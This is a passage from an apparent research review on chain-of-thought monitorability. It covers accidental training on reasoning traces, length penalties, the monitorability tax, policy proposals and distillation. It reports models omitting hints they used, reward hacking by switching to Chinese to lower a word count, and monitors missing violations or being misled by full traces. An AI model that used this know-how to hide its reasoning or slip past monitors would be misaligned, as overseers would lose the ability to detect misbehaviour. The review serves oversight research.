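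For rarer faults, Redwood suggests an automatic test. The developer takes a finished attempt, changes only the trace, and runs the reward code again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code has access to the trace. Testing each training environment separately would catch the fault even in environments that supply very few episodes. Redwood estimates that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that one person could build a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments in a couple of weeks.

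The outsiders who made these estimates describe their account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation. They guess that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking every environment for this mistake. They also don't regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, since the company wasn't relying heavily on the traces.

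In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own traces out of training. OpenAI disclosed its fault only later, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to detect such faults from a model's behaviour. Neither company knew about its fault until after it had trained several models. Redwood's broader criticism is that developers plan to judge the safety of future models with measurements that must be kept out of training. If a developer can't reliably keep the trace out of training, its other measurements may be compromised too, and it would not know which ones to trust.

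### How much pressure it takes

The share of exposed episodes is a poor guide to the damage because the total pressure also depends on the size of the run and on how much the trace affected each score. Redwood's reviewer assumes that weak pressure adds up linearly, so 100 episodes in which the trace has 1% of the influence on the reward would change the model about as much as one episode in which it has all the influence. He knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but it is untested at the scale of frontier training.

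Suppose graders see the trace in 1.5% of a run's 10 million attempts, or 150,000 attempts. If the trace has 1% of the influence on each of those rewards, the effect is equivalent to grading 1,500 attempts entirely on the trace. At the same rates, the equivalent for a run of 100 million attempts is 15,000. The MATS team saw clear changes in a small model after 10,000 attempts, with a penalty that applied only to the output. The same percentage could therefore be harmless in a smaller run and harmful in a larger one.

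OpenAI treats the size of its training runs as a commercial secret. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that even a very small fraction of such a run involves more reinforcement learning than was used in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. If so, small experiments would be a poor basis for concluding that a given amount of exposure is safe.

OpenAI's deliberate experiments avoid much of this problem because they used more exposed attempts than its accidents did. Their results make it unlikely that the accidents changed common features of the trace. They are weaker evidence about rare features, because training may change different features at very different speeds. Training has few chances to act on an admission that appears in one trace in a thousand, but the model can also drop that admission without performing worse.

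In their post about Anthropic, Redwood's researchers expect pressure on the reasoning trace to affect mainly what a model writes when it doesn't need to, and to improve its ability to solve hard problems without writing only a little. If they are right, monitorability would suffer first in the model's voluntary admissions and much later, if at all, in the steps of a difficult plan.

Accidental grading may also matter less than spillover from training on the output. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of Anthropic's training, but he doesn't think accidental grading is the main cause. He suspects that ordinary training on the output also shapes the reasoning trace, because the models don't distinguish sharply between the two. No measurement backs this informed guess, but it fits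 the spillover experiments and would explain why fixing the accidents might not restore much monitorability. According to the review of OpenAI's case, spillover and habits inherited from earlier models could also easily matter more than the small share of traces that OpenAI graded by mistake.

Redwood has asked OpenAI to repeat its deliberate experiments using properties closer to those that worry overseers, such as whether a model occasionally mentions misaligned intentions. Researchers could start with a model that makes such admissions at a known rate, train copies with different amounts of exposure, and measure how often each copy still makes them.

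## Shorter and longer reasoning

Every token of a chain of thought takes computing time and makes the user wait, so developers have a commercial reason to shorten it. How much information a monitor loses depends on why the chain of thought is short. A user may have lowered the reasoning effort without any change to the model, the developer may have trained the model to use fewer tokens, or the model may have become able to solve the task in fewer written steps.

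### Asking the same model to reason longer

When OpenAI ran its monitorability suite at different reasoning efforts, higher effort produced longer traces and higher monitorability. The model's parameters are the same at every effort, so differences in training can't explain the rise. However, a model at higher effort may also check more of its work, solve more problems and respond differently to a hint. The result supports raising reasoning effort to improve monitorability, but doesn't show that writing the same reasoning in more words would improve it.

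Forcing a model to write more is a poor substitute. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model with a larger token budget may still stop early, and that making it continue may produce text unlike anything in its training. The paper samples several traces instead. If a model omits a hint only because its trace is an incomplete account, some of its other attempts should include the hint. Suppose the hint changed the answer in n attempts, and c of those traces mention it. The chance that k traces picked at random include at least one mention is:

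faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two traces in ten mention the hint, someone who reads one trace has a 20% chance of seeing it and someone who reads five has a 78% chance, even though the individual traces are no more open. Higher effort may help partly for the same reason, because a longer trace gives the model more chances to mention something.

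### Follow-up questions

OpenAI also gave the monitor more text by asking the model follow-up questions. The researchers kept the original prompt, trace and answer in the model's context and asked about the property they were monitoring, for example whether the model had done "something sketchy". On average across the suite and four models (o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking), the questions improved monitorability, especially at low reasoning effort, and repeating them improved it further when the monitor could read every new trace. Developers can use this method only on runs that need closer inspection, instead of having the model reason longer on every task.

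The new answers helped the monitor less than the new traces did, and ordinary responses show the same gap. In *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers. Rates in such studies depend on how the text is judged. Two automatic classifiers in this one put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. Traces were about as long in the trace-only cases as in cases where both the trace and the answer mentioned the hint, so longer deliberation doesn't explain the gap.

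In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) found that eleven models mentioned a hint unprompted in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but said yes in 99.4% when asked afterwards whether they had noticed one. Every trial contained a hint, however, and a model can notice a hint without following it. Models followed even the most persuasive type, an appeal to a user's opinion, only 45.5% of the time. A monitor that treated each admission as proof of influence would therefore flag nearly every run and score close to zero on g-mean², whereas OpenAI's improvement is on a score that accounts for false alarms.

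Leading questions can also produce false admissions. When Mehta told models in advance to report any hints, they reported hints in 68.2% of the trials that contained none.

### How a length penalty enters the reward

The simplest way to train a model to be brief is to subtract a fixed amount for each token. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports what happened when researchers did this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta:

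reward = 1 if the answer is correct (otherwise 0) − 0.005 × number of tokens

After 50 training steps, the average response to primary-school arithmetic problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. On these figures, the average reward still rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the length penalty fell by more than the accuracy did.

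Researchers have designed more selective penalties. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three in the table below. The fourth adapts a method from *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) that shortens reasoning only on problems the model has already mastered.

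| Method | How it rewards brevity | Pressure on a response that is already short |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | Cuts every response off at a fixed limit, then scores what is left | None |
| L1 | States a target length in the prompt and deducts for missing it in either direction | Pushes it to be longer if it is below the target |
| Group length penalty | Gives the shortest correct response to a problem a bonus and the longest a deduction | Continues, because it compares responses only with each other |
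| Gated penalty | Penalises responses longer than the median, but only if every response to the problem is correct | None at or below the median |

In the gated version, the penalty rises linearly from 0 at the median length to 1 at the maximum. If the median response has 600 tokens and the longest has 1,000, an 800-token response loses half a point and the longest loses its entire reward.

### Which steps disappear first

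Early in training, length penalties mostly remove repetition. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a small DeepSeek model that repeatedly reconsidered its answer to "1+1=?" before training and answered directly afterwards. On mathematics problems, the trained model also backtracked less and used fewer words for each idea. These cuts probably do little harm to monitoring.

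The same penalty becomes more harmful as training continues. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that a model's shorter responses were at first more likely to be correct, so the penalty could shorten responses without reducing accuracy. This relationship weakened during training, and the penalty began to push the model towards thinking too little. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

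A length penalty also discourages sentences that are useful only to a monitor, such as a remark that the model will follow a professor's suggestion. Unlike a penalty on suspicious reasoning, it doesn't target these sentences specifically, but removing them may not reduce accuracy, so monitorability could fall before accuracy does.

### What compressed traces still reveal

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with their three methods on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They tested whether a monitor that read only the trace could detect when something in the prompt had changed the answer. In one test, the prompt revealed the user's views, and the monitor looked for signs that the model had adjusted its advice to suit them. In the other, a medical question came with a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong diagnosis.

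Monitorability held up well in the first test. No trained model's g-mean² score fell more than 0.08 below the original model's, although some traces were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces began with a summary of the user and related the answer to the user's views.

On the medical questions, the scores of most trained models fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a target of 512 tokens, the smallest the researchers used, which lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. With this target, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the remark, and the monitor judged that the model had ignored the remark in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the remark but wrote that the colleagues had "correctly" identified the answer, as if they had confirmed its own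 conclusion. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

These results may understate the risk of training on tasks that contain misleading cues. The mathematics problems had no remarks from colleagues or users, so training never penalized the models for mentioning them. The models had only learned a general habit of brevity. A length penalty on tasks with such cues would directly discourage models from mentioning the cues.

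Shorter reasoning can also change the behaviour a monitor has to detect. A remark about which diagnosis doctors make most often raised Olmo's probability of giving the suggested answer by 0.25 before training with the group length penalty and by 0.39 after. The trained models did not become more inclined to please users.

Faithfulness suffered more than monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it by having other models predict a model's answers to similar questions, with and without its trace on the original question. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides:

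score = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the original Olmo model, the trace raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which gives a score of 38%. L1 training shortened the model's traces by around 70% and lowered the score to about 21%. Across the three models, the score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings.

The main reason was that the trained models answered less consistently. In one task, Olmo predicted whether a patient had diabetes. Before training, it said yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and almost never for anyone else. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it also said yes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. It still cited glucose as the main factor in its traces, but a reader could no longer rely on this to predict its answers. The group length penalty did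 not cause this problem. It cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and slightly raised its score.

A larger model also lost some completeness. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues compressed GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with the gated penalty, and its average trace on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, shrank from 71 sentences to 24. Another model rated the traces for coverage and legibility, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score out of 4. Further training recovered part of the lost completeness.

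| Test | Score before | Score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 78.6% | 75.5% |

Coverage and legibility don't measure how many cases of misbehaviour a monitor would miss. The fall in accuracy suggests that training removed more than repetition. The researchers also looked for passages that noticeably changed the probability of the model's final answer. If compression had removed mainly filler, such passages should have become more frequent in what remained, but their frequency was 29.0% before compression and 26.4% after, a difference within the margin of error.

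Compressing the chain of thought can affect more than monitorability. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* that it often made models less safe, more prone to invent facts or less reliable across languages.

### Conflicting results on length pressure

*Reasoning Under Pressure: How Do Training Incentives Influence Chain-of-Thought Monitorability?* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of a length penalty. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, penalizing the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. Models learned to hack their reward by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word count would be low.

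Kaufmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that a length penalty made a model's record of coin flips too abbreviated to follow. Both results can be right because the monitors needed different amounts of text. A monitor needs every step to follow the coin, so each abbreviation removes information. But a single sentence is enough to reveal that a model is deferring to a user, and that sentence can survive heavy compression. How severely the reasoning is compressed also matters, as the results on the medical questions show.

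A result from Xiong and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that longer reasoning improves monitorability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three different limits on response length. Average g-mean² fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, although the longer limits gave slightly better performance. On code questions, it fell from 0.47 at the shortest limit to 0.30 at the longest.

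The researchers suggest that more room to reason during training encourages diffuse and repetitive reasoning, which is harder to monitor. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI varied the reasoning effort of models it had already trained, while Xiong and colleagues varied the conditions in which the model learned to reason. It also fits the evidence that mild length pressure removes mostly repetition. But the experiment used one very small model, and the lowest scores are close to the 0.25 a monitor could get by guessing.

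### When length is not the cause

Difficulty affects both the length of a trace and what it reveals, which can make the relationship between the two misleading. Suppose a model answers easy and hard questions that each contain a hint:

| Questions | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 tokens; 60% of traces mention the hint | 400 tokens; 70% mention it |
| Hard | 1,000 tokens; 20% mention it | 2,000 tokens; 30% mention it |

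At both effort levels, longer traces mention the hint less often, but raising the effort makes the model mention it more often on both kinds of question. Anthropic found that traces omitting a hint were longer than those mentioning it, which may have a similar explanation. That finding doesn't show that making a model reason longer would make it less likely to mention hints.

A stronger model may write less because it can do more of its reasoning in its activations, and the same ability may let it follow a hint or exploit a flaw without writing about it. Its traces would then be both shorter and less informative, but making them longer wouldn't restore the missing information. OpenAI thinks GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A shorter trace also isn't always harder to monitor. For example, a monitor loses nothing when a model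 leaves out a multiplication that the monitor can do itself.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found direct evidence that trace length alone doesn't explain the loss of monitorability. On the medical questions, Olmo with the smallest L1 target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen. The loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's traces from their original length (a correlation of 0.68). Heavy compression may damage a model's reasoning habits in ways the final token count doesn't reflect.

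Comparing traces of equal length can help separate these explanations. Researchers could give an older and a newer model the same questions and raise the newer model's reasoning effort until its traces were as long as the older one's. If the difference in monitorability disappeared, more reasoning would be a practical remedy. If it remained, the newer model would be revealing less in the same amount of text. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports such a gap between a modified version of GPT-OSS-20B and the original at similar trace lengths.

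Comparing models at equal accuracy shows a developer which one is easier to oversee, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the models may also differ in size and training. OpenAI compared models of different sizes in this way and found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could often match a larger one at low reasoning effort and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation.

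## The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is what a developer gives up to have a model that is easier to monitor. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues used the phrase for what developers lose by keeping the chain of thought out of the reward, such as the early drop in cheating that a penalty can bring. In December 2025, OpenAI measured what developers lose by instead replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length.

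### The model-family experiment

A model with more parameters does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations and less in its trace. OpenAI therefore thought that larger models might be harder to monitor than smaller ones of the same ability. It was also possible that smaller models would be harder to monitor, because they may be worse at using their traces.

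OpenAI trained a family of models in which the largest used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The larger models had more and wider layers. OpenAI then trained every model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks.

The researchers ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort and, at each level, recorded its g-mean² score on OpenAI's monitorability suite and its capability, measured by average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and CodeForces (competitive programming).

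The comparison uses equal pass rates because the larger models would also have solved more tasks at the same effort. Scores between the measured efforts are interpolated. For example, if a model scores 0.60 when it solves 50% of the tasks and 0.70 when higher effort lets it solve 60%, its estimated score at 55% is 0.65.

A smaller model at higher reasoning effort could generally solve about as many tasks as a large model at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. However, it used more compute because it had to write many more tokens.

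### Extra compute and lost capability

OpenAI's page uses "monitorability tax" in two senses. One is a compute tax, the extra compute a smaller model needs to match a larger model's capability. The other is a capability tax, the capability a developer loses by using a given amount of compute on the smaller model instead of on more reasoning from the larger one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a large model has 100 billion parameters and a small one has 20 billion. The compute for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the large model uses five times as much per token. One unit of compute is the amount the large model needs to write 1,000 tokens.

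| Model and effort (hypothetical) | Tokens per task | Compute | Tasks solved | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, low effort | 1,000 | 1 unit | 60% | 0.55 |
| Small, medium effort | 8,000 | 1.6 units | 60% | 0.70 |
| Large, medium effort | 4,000 | 4 units | 70% | 0.62 |
| Small, high effort | 20,000 | 4 units | 67% | 0.78 |

A developer running the large model at low effort could switch to the small one at medium effort. The small model would solve as many tasks and score 0.15 higher on monitorability, but it would use 0.6 more units of compute per task, a tax of 60%.

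Now suppose the developer has a fixed budget of 4 units per task. The large model would solve 70% of tasks and the small one 67%, so choosing the small one lowers capability by 3 percentage points and raises monitorability by 0.16. If the monitor clears 95% of good runs in both cases, it catches about 82 of every 100 bad runs from the small model and 65 from the large one. The budget is four times what the large model uses at low effort, but that increase isn't part of the tax here because the developer uses 4 units with either model.

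OpenAI similarly describes its real results as a slight loss of capability in exchange for much greater monitorability. It adds that developers may have to accept such a tax to deploy more capable models safely in high-stakes settings.

### What the comparison leaves out

OpenAI trained each model only once, so it could not tell how much results vary between training runs. The medium-sized model's monitorability was far from the trend, which OpenAI thinks could be due to chance. If chance can move one model that far, small differences between models of neighbouring sizes are weak evidence of a real effect. The difference between the smallest and largest models is less likely to be due to chance.

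The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. A small model that matches a large one on competition mathematics may do worse on unfamiliar tasks, in which case the true capability tax would be higher than the measured one.

OpenAI did not consider waiting time either. A model writes its tokens one after another, so a long trace takes time even when each token takes little compute. In the hypothetical example, the small model writes five times as many tokens as the large one for the same compute. If it writes each token two and a half times as fast, the user still waits twice as long. That may not matter for an overnight research task, but it would matter to a customer waiting for a reply in a chat.

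Extra reasoning can raise a smaller model's capability only to a limit, and some tasks still require the largest model. For those tasks, the developer can raise the large model's reasoning effort, which also tends to improve monitorability, or accept that some will remain unsolved.

Developers can also give extra compute to the monitor. When OpenAI had several monitors read the work of GPT-5 Thinking, the more capable monitors generally did better, and those that could reason improved when they reasoned for longer. In a test with o4-mini, extra reasoning by the monitor helped more when it could read the trace than when it saw only the actions and answer. Using a better monitor doesn't change the agent's capability, but the monitor can't recover information that the agent never wrote down.

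A longer trace justifies its extra compute only if the monitor uses it well. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports a case in which access to the full trace made monitoring worse. The UK AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security scenario. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the higher miss rate or give the number of cases. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. A plausible explanation in the trace could also lead a monitor to excuse an action it would otherwise have flagged.

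### DeepSeek's reward for using one language

DeepSeek paid a more direct price for readable reasoning when it trained R1. Its models tended to mix languages in their traces, so DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the reward is the proportion of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

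language-consistency reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 200-word trace with 30 words in Chinese and the rest in English would earn 0.85 if the target language were English.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of this reward by training a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. The smaller model also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. The reward kept the language of its traces consistent, whereas without it they became steadily less consistent as training continued. With the reward, the model performed comparably on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. This is a capability tax, although DeepSeek measured it on the smaller model and it could be different for R1 itself.

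It is less clear how much the reward improved monitorability, because a monitor that reads Chinese could already follow the mixed-language traces. The experiment measured language consistency and benchmark performance, but not whether a monitor detected more misbehaviour.

The reward also puts optimisation pressure directly on the trace, but this probably does little harm. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, the reward is independent of the output reward, because a model can describe a plan to cheat as easily in English as in a mixture of languages.

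A method that preserves monitorability with little loss of performance on one task may reduce performance more on another, as the MATS team found with its fixes for feedback spillover.

### Why a developer might not pay

Developers have some reasons to keep models monitorable. Traces that contain explicit references to cheating help them find training tasks that need repair, and an agent that causes serious damage is expensive for the company that built it. However, the developer bears the whole monitorability tax but receives only part of the benefit.

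Suppose switching to a less readable form of reasoning would save a company $100 million a year and cause an expected $300 million of harm, $50 million of it to the company itself. The company would profit from the switch, even though the total expected harm is three times the saving.

Competition makes this worse, because a company that accepts the tax may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) calls this a coordination problem. All developers might benefit if everyone kept reasoning in human language, yet each might abandon it for fear of being outcompeted. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* describes the same pressure on safety measures generally, noting that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system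 without comparable ones.

Even a mistaken belief that a competitor has traded monitorability for capability could start such a race. In September 2026, according to TNW (2026), reports claimed that OpenAI might have deliberately made Astra's reasoning less visible to make the model more capable. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

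Companies sometimes accept drawbacks for the sake of safety. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back. But a company willing to release a model a few months late may be unwilling to sell one that is permanently weaker or slower.

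Developers can reduce the total monitorability tax by accepting it only where monitoring matters most. If 5% of requests are high-stakes and those need 60% more compute, the total cost of running the models rises by only 3%, assuming all requests normally cost the same. But it is hard to know in advance which requests are high-stakes, especially when an agent works for hours and a routine task can become risky.

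### Proposals for sharing the cost

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers publish monitorability evaluations and, all else equal, avoid training traces to "look nice". The "all else equal" condition weakens the advice considerably because it excludes the cases where there is a monitorability tax. The recommendation gives no guidance on how much capability a developer should give up.

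Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. Which of these is necessary depends on how large the tax is compared with the benefit to society. Companies might keep a voluntary promise if the tax is small, but a large tax would give each of them a strong reason to break it, and a law in one country wouldn't bind competitors elsewhere. The report therefore sketches ways to verify compliance.

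*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of the report's authors, calls the size of the tax a key question for whether such policies are feasible. The largest unknown is how much more efficient models would be if they reasoned in "neuralese", internal numerical states instead of words. OpenAI's experiment varied model size and reasoning effort, so it doesn't answer this. The author was less confident than at the start of the project because of the risk that such policies backfire, which the post treats as real. The post also suggests reducing the tax by finding cheaper ways to train models that reason well in readable text.

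In November 2026, Pachocki proposed limits on AI capability. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* describes a plan in which developers would commit not to cross agreed limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, where lower values mean better predictions. If all developers kept to the agreement, each would hold back more capable models, and none would lose ground to a rival that refused to wait. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki gave neither an initial limit nor a starting date.

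Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each giving the whole text a negative log-probability of 910. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 910 / 1,300 = 0.70. If the other uses 1,700 tokens, its log-perplexity is about 0.54, so it would seem much further ahead. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, as long as both companies tested on the same text.

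Perplexity also covers only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's published values changed little over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved greatly through later stages of training. A perplexity limit would have permitted most of that progress. This matters less if the limit is meant to protect monitoring, because better prediction is one of the things that lets a model reason without writing out its steps.

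However, a limit on perplexity alone might encourage developers to make models more capable by changing the architecture instead. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements, and one suggested by Redwood Research would help here. Redwood wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much complex reasoning their architectures allow without any of it appearing in the trace.

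Any agreement also depends on developers publishing comparable information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that they give outside researchers access to traces and report four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the trace adds to detection. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none covered all four. These indicators would show whether a model is monitorable, but not how large a monitorability tax its developer accepted. To show that, developers would also have to publish capability and compute at several reasoning efforts, as OpenAI did for its model family.

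### When a model needs little written reasoning

Switching to a smaller model improves monitorability only if that model has to write down what a larger one could work out in its activations. A model's size doesn't reliably predict whether it will need to do this. Even in the 3-billion-parameter model that Yu and colleagues trained, many answers were already determined before the model wrote any reasoning.

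OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without a written chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence on pretraining. Both kinds of improvement could also apply to small models. A future small model might do tasks without a written chain of thought that only a large model could do that way in 2025, and running it for longer would then increase monitorability less than OpenAI's experiment suggests.

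A developer can decide for each request whether to use a smaller model or have it reason for longer, but can't change a model's architecture that way. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token of its trace. This seems to make the models more capable and may make their reasoning less transparent. A developer who builds this into a model can't remove it for one sensitive request by asking for more tokens. Keeping an older model available would let the developer handle such requests without the change, but they would lose whatever the newer model does better.

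The trade will probably last longest on tasks that remain hard even for the newest models. Where misbehaviour is easy, a developer could spend compute on a much longer trace and still find no mention of the misbehaviour.

OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. If this is right, companies will have to give up more with each generation to keep monitorability at any fixed level, and a company that insists on that level will fall further behind competitors that do not.

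## Training on another model's reasoning

Developers can teach a model to reason without rewarding it, by training it on chains of thought that another model wrote. They often do this before any reinforcement learning begins. The new model learns to write out its reasoning the way the other model does, and may also learn to leave out the same things.

### How distillation works

In distillation, developers collect responses from one model, the teacher, and fine-tune a second model, the student, to predict them. If the teacher responds to a prompt x with a trace z and an output y, training adjusts the student to reduce:

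loss = −log π(z | x) − log π(y | x, z)

Here π is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's text. In this basic form, nobody scores the student's own attempts.

According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek made small versions of R1 by fine-tuning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples generated by R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It did not use reinforcement learning on the small models. Qwen3-8B was also trained without reinforcement learning and learned to reason from a much larger Qwen3 model.

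Many of the small-model experiments on monitorability therefore start with models already trained on another model's reasoning. Xiong and colleagues trained a distilled version of R1, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B. Their results show how further training changes reasoning habits learned from a teacher model.

Developers also fine-tune base models on long traces to prepare them for reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues describe this "cold start" as common practice. If the traces come from an earlier reasoning model, the new model can pick up the earlier one's habits before reinforcement learning begins.

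Distillation can also come at the end of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes long-to-short distillation, in which a compute-intensive teacher model explores and checks solutions at length, and a student model that uses less compute learns to imitate the good ones. The student may then write only a short version of reasoning that the teacher needed to do in full.

Companies also distil their competitors' models. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents found that the practice had spread from research into mainstream industrial use in China, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A competitor may see only a summary of the teacher's reasoning trace, since OpenAI recommends showing users a cleaned-up version. A student trained on such summaries would learn to write reasoning that resembles them and lacks whatever they left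 out.

### Copying the form without the function

Suppose a teacher model multiplies 17 by 24. Its trace contains the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, and its output is 408. A student model can learn to predict that output by following the steps, copying the last number in the trace, or working out the product in its activations. The loss is the same in each case, so it does not favor the method described in the trace.

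Most of the tokens that the student learns to predict also belong to the trace. If a trace has 2,000 tokens and the output has 20, the trace makes up about 99% of the total. The student therefore gets a lot of practice at writing reasoning like its teacher's, whether or not its answers depend on that reasoning.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this kind of dependence in an older 175-billion-parameter model by altering its reasoning, for example by adding mistakes, and checking whether its answer changed. In the multiplication example, this would mean changing 68 to 78 and letting the model continue. A model that uses the steps should then answer 418, while one that ignores them would still answer 408.

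The paper also suggests that style alone could improve answers. Careful-sounding reasoning might prompt a model to imitate a more careful author, even if the reasoning is unfaithful. If so, higher accuracy after distillation would be weak evidence that the student uses the steps it has learned to write.

However, a small student often can't work out its teacher's answers without the reasoning trace. On those problems, using the steps helps it predict the output, so distillation can teach the student to rely on its reasoning as well as to imitate how the teacher's reasoning looks. This reliance is least assured on problems the student can solve without writing anything. Outcome-based reinforcement learning also does least to keep a trace informative on those problems.

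A student can also learn directly from a teacher's responses to leave influences out of its reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, R1 failed to mention 61% of the hints it used. A student trained on such a response would be trained to follow the hint without mentioning it in its reasoning. Prompts with planted hints are probably rare in distillation data, but a teacher can leave out other influences too.

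### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

There is little direct evidence on whether distilled models are more or less faithful than models trained by reinforcement learning. The most relevant study, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), compared distilled models with other reasoning models and ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The distilled models relied more on their traces, and their confidence in their answers rose systematically as they reasoned. This is evidence that distillation copies more than the form of the reasoning.

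The paper offers two possible explanations. Training on R1's worked procedures may have taught the students to apply such procedures to a wider range of problems. The students also had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer and so may encourage traces that please people. The other models did have it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of leaving this stage out. If the second explanation is right, later training a distilled model to be agreeable could remove the advantage.

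A model can rely on its trace and still be hard to monitor. Its answer may depend on every calculation in the trace without the model writing that it chose them to please the user.

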